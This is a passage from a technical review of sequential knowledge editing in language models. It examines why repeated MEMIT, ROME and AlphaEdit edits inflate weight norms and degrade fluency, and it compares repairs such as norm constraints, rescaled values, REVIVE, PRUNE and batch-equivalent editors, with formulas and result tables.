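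They call this "importance hacking" and see it as the hidden reason the edits work, with the edited layers overriding everything else. The evidence for this explanation is poor. The MEMIT-edited Llama-3-8B, in which five layers supplied 85% of the total, scored at chance on the facts it was edited to learn. Liu and colleagues also showed that edits don't need unusually long values. When they rescaled each new value to a standard length in 1,000 single MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy stayed at 98.2% and generalisation improved slightly. Even among the quarter of facts whose values they shortened most, efficacy fell only from 100% to 99.2%.

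The idea has more support as an explanation of the damage. Later layers learned in training to process a certain distribution of hidden states, and Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT moves the hidden states away from that distribution. They recorded hidden states at the edited layer for 1,000 factual prompts unrelated to the edits. After 100 edits the average had shifted and the states were more spread out, and after 500 edits both effects were much stronger. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* also found that the hidden states changed in length and direction and moved to a different region.

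These measurements show that the weights grow, that the edited layers' outputs grow with them, and that the hidden states drift. It is a reasonable inference that the drift causes later layers to fail. The link from that failure to repetition is the least certain. The enlarged layers might add nearly the same vector at every token, so that the prediction hardly depends on the text and the model keeps choosing the same few words. This would fit the chance-level results after long series of edits, where the subject of a prompt no longer affected the model's preference between two answers. But Gupta and colleagues measured only the size of the layers' outputs and didn't test how similar they are from one token to the next.

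The size of the weights also doesn't reliably predict how repetitive a model becomes. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, GPT-J had the 200-fold increase in weight norm and a fluency score of 594, only 28 points below the unedited model. Llama-3-8B had a much smaller increase in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, and its fluency was 373. GPT-J was still badly damaged, with its consistency score falling from 29.6 to 5.2. Large weights are evidently associated with incoherent text, but that text isn't necessarily repetitive.

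### Repairs that limit size

Interventions provide better evidence about causes than measurements of a collapsing model. Gupta and colleagues tried two separately, early stopping and a norm constraint, which adds a penalty on the size of the weight change to MEMIT's objective:

$$\lambda_n \left\|\hat{W} - W\right\|^2$$

In the formula for the update, this adds $\lambda_n I$ to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. The two together make up the method ENCORE. These are the scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

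| Model | Repair to MEMIT | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 560.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Norm constraint | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 523.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 81.0 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 442.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Early stopping | 88.4 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 542.1 |
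| Llama-2-7B | Norm constraint | 90.9 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 539.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Both (ENCORE) | 92.6 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 560.2 |

On Llama-3-8B, the norm constraint preserved most of the edits and maintained performance on the language tasks for much longer, but it did not make the text less repetitive. Early stopping raised fluency by 187 points but preserved far fewer edits than the norm constraint. This difference suggests that more than one process caused the damage. On Llama-2-7B, the two methods had similar effects on fluency, each raising it by about 100 points.

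Overconfidence can't be the whole cause of repetition either. EMMET produces the most overconfident edits, yet Llama-3-8B had a fluency of 567 after 10,000 of them, and early stopping changed that score by less than three points. On GPT-2 XL, early stopping made EMMET's text slightly more repetitive, with fluency falling from 570 to 555. A norm constraint didn't help EMMET. On Llama-2-7B, the constraint setting that was best for editing gave worse results on the language tasks than no constraint.

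Liu and colleagues argue that limiting the size of each update leaves the feedback loop in place, because the values can still grow. Their own repair, Norm-Anchor Scaling, acts on the values. Before a series starts, they run 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model and calculate the typical length $\tau$ of the new values. Every later edit then writes

$$v_{\text{new}} = \tau\,\frac{\hat{v}}{\|\hat{v}\|}$$

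where $\hat{v}$ is the value that the search found. Once the old values have become longer than $\tau$, an edit shrinks the weights instead of enlarging them, so the norm stays bounded. The exact length matters little. Setting $\tau$ anywhere between 4.6 and 6.0 on Llama-3-8B, where the standard procedure gives 5.3, changed the overall score after 4,000 edits by less than a point.

With MEMIT, the repair delayed the collapse of Llama-3-8B from about 400 single edits to 1,500, and that of GPT-J from 1,600 to 3,200. It didn't prevent either, so something other than growing values also damages these models. The repair worked much better with AlphaEdit, which already restricts the direction of each change. These are the scores after all 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time:

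| Model | Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 15.1 | 83.7 | 622.2 | 29.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.7 | 508.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit, rescaled values | 98.7 | 60.8 | 584.6 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 50.0 | 555.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit, rescaled values | 98.0 | 60.4 | 619.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 69.0 | 626.2 | 33.5 |
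| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit, rescaled values | 90.4 | 73.2 | 624.1 | 30.6 |

GPT-J is again the safest model to judge by, because its scores before editing were plausible. Rescaling restored about two thirds of the fluency it had lost under AlphaEdit. Rescaling also made ENCORE work on the long series of real Wikidata changes where it had failed before. After 32,541 edits, the model answered 76.8% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 4.8% without rescaling.

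### Is it the size or the shape of the change?

Some researchers blame the shape of the accumulated change. Their accounts rest on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, p_i\, q_i^T$$

Each part takes the component of the input along the direction $q_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $p_i$. The directions $q_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $p_i$.

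In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability to the edited matrix's condition number, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. They prove an upper limit on how far a stored key would have to move for the edited matrix to still return the key's old value, and this limit rises with the condition number. In Llama-2-7B, the condition number rose rapidly under ROME, MEMIT and MEND.

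The argument has a gap because, in a running model, the key doesn't move to compensate for the edit. The value changes instead, by $\Delta k$, which doesn't depend on $\sigma_{\min}$. In their measurements, $\sigma_{\min}$ also hardly changed while $\sigma_{\max}$ kept growing, so the rising condition number is mostly another sign of growing weights. The largest singular value of MEMIT's accumulated change was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200.

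Their repair, PRUNE, takes the total change after a series of edits and compresses any singular value larger than the largest one in the original matrix. In the series of 200 ROME edits to the definitions of concepts, this raised accuracy on factual questions from zero to 22.2%, the summarisation score from 4.6 to 10.6, and efficacy from 10.1% to 35.8%. Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE only once, after the last edit, so much of the lost ability must still have been in the model, masked by a few directions in which the change was too large.

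However, PRUNE doesn't protect the model for long. When Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B one edit at a time, it collapsed as early with PRUNE as with plain MEMIT. After 10,000 edits in batches with PRUNE, Zhang and colleagues measured a fluency of 571 and a consistency of 1.9, which suggests that the text was varied but made no sense.

The size and condition number of $W$ can't fully explain the damage. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying $W$ by an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects its outputs, leaves both unchanged. Yet a random rotation would send every output in a wrong direction. *O-Edit* (2024) similarly concludes from experiments that keeping the total change small is necessary for long series of edits but not enough, because the direction of the change also matters.

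Zhang and colleagues locate the damage in the dominant singular directions, those with the largest singular values. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds. Editing scores and performance on language tasks held up until about round 10 but had collapsed by round 20. Over the same period, the dominant directions of the edited matrix gradually rotated until they were almost perpendicular to the original ones.

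This finding overlaps with the one about size. If an edit adds a part with a larger singular value than any in the original matrix, that part becomes the new dominant direction, even if the old ones remain. The timing also fits poorly with the claim that distortion comes first, because the paper's overall measure of similarity between the old and new dominant parts dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds.

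Their repair, REVIVE, removes from each update everything that reads from or writes to the dominant directions, by default those that make up the top 10% of the sum of singular values. They applied it to MEMIT for 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.0 | 89.7 | 635.5 | 24.2 |
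| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 62.3 | 48.1 | 522.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 62.2 | 603.2 | 29.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 15.2 | 83.5 | 622.0 | 29.6 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 54.0 | 53.6 | 594.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT with REVIVE | 97.6 | 66.5 | 616.5 | 40.7 |

REVIVE restored the edits and most of the fluency. With REVIVE, Llama-3-8B kept an average of 86% of its performance on language tasks across several editing methods. REVIVE also works with methods outside the locate-then-edit family. After 1,000 single edits to GPT-J with MEND, it raised fluency from 488 to 619.

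REVIVE controls both direction and size, so these results don't show that only direction matters. With REVIVE, the weight norm in layer 3 of GPT-J rose from 106 to only 163, compared with 20,947 without it. This is probably because the implementation recalculates the dominant directions from the current matrix before each update, so any direction that earlier edits have enlarged enough also becomes protected and stops growing.

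### Do small changes leave the text intact?

Premise 4 is that small changes in a layer's output leave the text intact. The collapse of heavily edited models doesn't refute it, because by then the changes are no longer small. A fairer test is models in which rescaled values or protected directions kept the weights close to their original size. With these repairs, GPT-J's fluency was 585 and 617 after many thousands of edits, compared with 622 before. The premise is therefore roughly right in the limited sense that moderate changes don't make a model repeat itself much. But neither study had people read the text, and specificity was still 17 to 23 points below the unedited model's.

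An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also counts against the premise's assumption that all changes of the same size are equally harmful. They divided the singular directions of Llama-3-8B's matrices into ten groups by singular value and added random changes of equal norm to one group at a time. Changes to the groups with the largest singular values harmed performance on language tasks much more than changes to the group with the smallest.

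In the main version of the test, they altered how the matrix responds to each group of input directions. This version is inconclusive because ordinary text may use the dominant input directions more, so the same change in the weights could cause a larger change in the output. In a second version, they altered the output directions instead and spread the random changes evenly over the inputs. This moved the output by the same distance on average for every group, but changes along the dominant output directions were still the most harmful.

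Later layers are therefore more sensitive to some changes than to others of the same length, but the squared error that ROME and MEMIT minimise is the same for all of them.

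## Editing one after another compared with editing all at once

MEMIT can write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one update and leave its text about as fluent as before. When the same method writes the same kind of facts one at a time, models fail long before the 10,000th edit.

### What the covariance leaves out

The batch formula contains all the new keys, so it can balance the new facts against each other. When edits are made one after another, each update uses only its own key and $C$, which describes the original store and does not include the facts written since then.

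The effect already appears in the store with keys $(1, 0)$ for the Space Needle, $(0.6, 0.8)$ for the Eiffel Tower and $(0, 1)$ for a third landmark. Suppose ROME has just written a new value for the Space Needle and now edits the Eiffel Tower, whose key is $k$:

$$C^{-1}k = (0.3,\ 0.4), \qquad k^T C^{-1} k = 0.5$$

The Space Needle's key receives $0.3/0.5$, or 60%, of the new residual, so the value ROME just wrote for it is now wrong by that amount. Editing both landmarks at once avoids this error because their keys are linearly independent, so one matrix can map both to their new values exactly. However, the third landmark's value then changes by 1.25 times the Eiffel Tower's residual minus 0.75 times the Space Needle's.

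An obvious remedy is to add $kk^T$ to $C$ for each key after editing it. Doing this for the Space Needle lowers the share from 60% to 37%, and adding $kk^T$ ten times lowers it to 8%.

### Three ways to edit in sequence

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, by Liu and colleagues, sorts sequential editors by how they treat past edits. For single facts, all of them have the form

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + d_t\, k_t^T A_t^{-1}$$

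and they differ in the matrix $A_t$ and the vector $d_t$:

| Type of editor | $A_t$ | $d_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| No history | $C_0 + k_t k_t^T$ | $r_t$ |
| Past keys added | $C_0 + \sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^T$ | $r_t$ |
| Batch-equivalent | $C_0 + \sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^T$ | $r_t - (W_{t-1} - W_0)\,k_t$ |

Plain MEMIT, applied repeatedly, keeps no record of earlier edits. AlphaEdit, in its usual form, includes the keys from earlier edits when it computes a new one. The new batch-equivalent editor has, after every edit, exactly the matrix that a single batch of all the edits so far would have produced.

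The proof is short. Let $r_i = v_i - W_0 k_i$ be the residuals measured from the original matrix, and let $B_t = \sum_{i \le t} r_i k_i^T$. The batch solution for $t$ facts is $\Delta_t = B_t A_t^{-1}$. Separate out the newest fact, and use $B_{t-1} = \Delta_{t-1}A_{t-1}$ and $A_{t-1} = A_t - k_t k_t^T$:

$$\Delta_t = \left(\Delta_{t-1}A_{t-1} + r_t k_t^T\right)A_t^{-1} = \Delta_{t-1} + \left(r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t\right)k_t^T A_t^{-1}$$

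This is the last row of the table. An editor therefore needs to keep only the original weights and the running sums $A_t$ and $B_t$, not a list of past facts.

The vector in brackets equals $v_t - W_{t-1}k_t$, the difference between the target and what the edited matrix returns. An editor that only adds past keys can also compute its residual from the edited matrix, but it normally searches for the target on the edited model, starting from the value that earlier edits have left. The batch-equivalent editor takes its targets from the original model. If edits to other subjects have changed the Eiffel Tower's value, a batch-equivalent edit to the Eiffel Tower corrects for that change, whereas the editor that only adds past keys puts its own change on top.

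Statisticians know this recursion as recursive least squares. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had already applied it to model editing in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, with an extra penalty on the distance from the original weights. They report stable results for 10,000 edits on versions of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5.

### How fast the weights can grow

A store with one-dimensional keys shows how the three types differ. Suppose it holds one old key equal to 1, and every edit also has the key 1 and the residual $r$. Without history, each edit adds $r/2$. With past keys added, the edits add $r/2$, $r/3$, $r/4$ and so on. The batch-equivalent total after $t$ edits is $tr/(t+1)$. After 10,000 edits, the weight has moved by $5{,}000\,r$ without history, about $8.8\,r$ with past keys added, and just under $r$ with the batch-equivalent type.

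Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the weight norm that follow the same pattern:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{No history:} \quad & \|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{r_{\max}}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\; t \\
\text{Past keys added:} \quad & \|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{r_{\max}k_{\max}}{\alpha}\,(1 + \ln t) \\
\text{Batch-equivalent:} \quad & \|W_t\| \le \|W_0\| + \frac{r_{\max}k_{\max}}{\alpha}
\end{aligned}$$

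Here $r_{\max}$ and $k_{\max}$ are the lengths of the longest residual and the longest key, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C_0$, and $\alpha$ is a lower limit on how much the keys use any direction.

The linear bound depends on $r_{\max}$ staying fixed, so it doesn't contradict the exponential growth that *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* reports for MEMIT. If residuals instead lengthen in proportion to the weight norm, as in the feedback loop, the bound becomes exponential too. Liu and colleagues accept that the bounds on keys and residuals can grow with the weights near collapse. A batch-equivalent editor avoids this problem as long as its keys and residuals come from the original model, because growth in the edited weights can't then affect them.

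The other two bounds have a different weakness. A positive $\alpha$ requires the edited keys to cover every direction, which takes at least as many edits as a key has entries. That is 14,336 in Llama-3-8B, more than the 10,000 edits in the experiments. With fewer edits, the argument behind the linear bound still limits the batch-equivalent change, but only to

$$\|W_t - W_0\| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,\sqrt{t}$$

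The measured norms are more consistent with slow growth than with no growth. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of layer 4 rose from 170 after 1,000 batch-equivalent edits to 212 after 10,000, and the norms of the other four edited layers rose by 4% to 12%. These increases are tiny compared with the 200-fold increase in GPT-J under ordinary MEMIT. Without history, the norm swung up and down from one edit to the next, most of all in GPT-J, so a smooth curve describes only the trend.

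### Ten thousand single edits

Liu and colleagues built all three versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit and made 10,000 edits with each, one fact per update. The versions without history typically failed after a few hundred edits. Those with past keys added lasted for thousands, but with MEMIT, the weight norm shot up at around 6,000 edits, and both the edits and performance on a sentiment task declined sharply. The batch-equivalent versions still worked at the end. These are the results for batch-equivalent MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

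| Facts | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | MMLU | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| CounterFact | 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 |
| CounterFact | 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| zsRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 | 82.5 |

An edit counts as successful here only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. The two-point drop on MMLU is small. All the benchmark scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each test had 200 questions, so two points would be four questions.

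A low specificity score on this strict version of the CounterFact test doesn't by itself show much damage, because even an unedited model often doesn't rank the right answer first. GRACE, an editor that keeps new facts in a separate store and leaves the weights alone, scored only 21.6% on Llama-3-8B. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8% on the same model after 10,000 edits, so it did little harm to neighbouring facts there. On Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 11.3% to 8.8%, so the model lost about a fifth of the neighbouring facts it still got right after 1,000 edits.

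This experiment is also the best test of Premise 5, that the store is the same as when the editor measured $C$. The premise holds for a single update but fails in a sequence. This failure matters, because adding past keys to $C$ raises the number of edits a model can take before it collapses from hundreds to thousands. To prevent collapse, the editor also has to stop taking its targets from a model that earlier edits have already changed.

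### Where the equivalence breaks down

The equivalence is mathematically exact, but rounding errors break it in practice. The fastest version of the algorithm updates the inverse of $A_t$ after every edit, and the errors accumulate. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, its efficacy was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for a true batch. Recomputing the inverse each time gave 88.2%, and only recomputing the whole change from the original weights matched the batch. The fast version made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT, but part of the accuracy in the table above requires giving up that speed.

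The theorem also covers only one edited layer, or several layers that each have an independent objective. It doesn't cover MEMIT's procedure, because a change to layer 4 alters the keys and residuals at layer 5. The main experiments avoided this problem by giving each layer its own objective. When Liu and colleagues used MEMIT's procedure with targets from the original model, efficacy on CounterFact was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for a single batch. With targets from the current model, efficacy was 93.8% on CounterFact and 98.3% on zsRE, where it was seven points above the batch. Targets from the current model can therefore be better than original ones when layers depend on each other, if the editor still computes the total change from the original weights.

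These experiments don't address the problem of facts that change more than once. Suppose an editor records a new prime minister and, two years later, the next one. If both edits have the same key, the batch solution moves the value towards the average of the two targets, as it does for several facts about one person. To prevent this, the editor would have to subtract the outdated pair from $A_t$ and $B_t$, which means storing the key and residual of every fact that might change again.

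Liu and colleagues tested short answers and four classification or multiple-choice tasks, and measured the size of the changes to weights and outputs. They didn't test generated text or measure fluency, consistency or perplexity. MEMIT kept good fluency after one batch of 10,000 edits, but that batch used MEMIT's way of dividing a change among layers, so the result may not hold with independent objectives for each layer. Independent objectives could be riskier, since fluency fell by more than half when He and colleagues wrote one fact into six layers of GPT-J with separate ROME edits.

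### Trimming each update afterwards

Some repairs leave the editor as it is and trim each update before adding it to the weights. Gu and colleagues proposed one called RECT, which divides every entry of the update by the weight it will change, keeps the 40% of entries with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. They had noticed that one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL changed a fifth of the weights by more than 7.7%, and that after 15 edits 73% of the weights had changed by more than that amount.

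In tests by Gu and colleagues, RECT kept over 94% of efficacy and generalisation, more than trimming the same proportion of entries at random did. It also preserved summarisation and question answering better than untrimmed edits did, but sentiment analysis remained difficult. They left open whether RECT would work for longer series of edits.

Liu and colleagues tested RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE on a longer series of edits. AdaEdit discards the parts of an update with small singular values. SPHERE, from *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), keeps updates away from the main directions of the weights. Its inventors report that it edits 16% better on average than the best alternative. When applied to AlphaEdit without history on Llama-3-8B, all four methods delayed the collapse by at most a few hundred edits. Stronger trimming also weakened the edits.

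The theory is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it. Trimming never lengthens an update, so the upper bound on the weights still grows linearly, but the weights themselves could grow much more slowly. REVIVE, which also filters updates, did keep models working through 10,000 edits, but it applied them in batches of 100, so it updated the weights only 100 times.

### When early edits help later ones

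Another group of editors lasts much longer without adding past keys to $C$. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, trace their success to what they call lifelong normalisation. For each fact, these editors take the key and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They then standardise every entry $z$ of both vectors:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - m_t}{\sigma_t}$$

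where $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. The update comes from a least-squares problem with a penalty on its size, sometimes after a small extra network has processed the standardised vectors.

Ma and colleagues ran the second half of a series of edits to Llama-3-8B twice, once after the first half and once on a fresh model. These edits worked better after the first half, the opposite of what happens with MEMIT. The proposed reason is that early edits improve the estimates of $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$, which makes later updates more accurate and less likely to interfere with each other. Consistent with this, consecutive updates were nearly orthogonal. The topic of the early facts seems to matter little, since warming up the editor on medical facts worked as well on zsRE as warming it up on zsRE itself.

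Their own editor, StableEdit, made 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, using real changes from Wikidata. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 24.9% to 72.4%. Accuracy on unrelated questions also rose, from 38.9% to 53.8%, probably because so many edits in one question format taught the model the format. Accuracy on unrelated questions is therefore a poor measure of what the model kept. On five classification tasks, performance stayed close to the original through 30,000 edits.

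Without normalisation, the edits to Mistral-7B had no effect, as efficacy was 39.13%, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model. Ma and colleagues describe performance without normalisation as a collapse, but that doesn't fit at least this result, where normalisation made the updates large enough to work. Their proof also limits the size of each update rather than the total. The total change from orthogonal updates of equal length grows with the square root of their number, which is slower than linear growth but not bounded.

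### Batches in diffusion language models

Park and Jo tested larger and larger batches on LLaDA and Dream, two masked diffusion models. They adapted MEMIT to these models and, unlike Liu and colleagues, measured the fluency of generated text. They used the same 100 openings each time and let the model continue for 64 tokens:

| Model | Measure | Before editing | 500 facts | 1,000 facts | 2,000 facts |
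|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Fluency | 5.37 | 5.38 | 5.46 | 5.49 |
| LLaDA | Six general tasks (%) | 76.3 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| LLaDA | Specificity (%) | 17.7 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Dream | Fluency | 4.43 | 4.68 | 4.45 | 4.64 |
| Dream | Six general tasks (%) | 70.5 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| Dream | Specificity (%) | 17.4 | 20.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 |

Fluency scores are usually multiplied by 100, but these are not, so a text of 64 different words would score about 6. None of the measures declined steadily as the batch grew. This fits the view that repeated updates cause most of the damage, although 2,000 facts is a modest batch and each batch went into a fresh model.

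Edits were less reliable when the new answer was long. For four-token answers, efficacy was 27% on LLaDA and 89% on Llama-3-8B. MEMIT had fitted the value only to the first pass, when the whole answer is still masked. Fitting it to partly filled answers as well raised efficacy to 73%.
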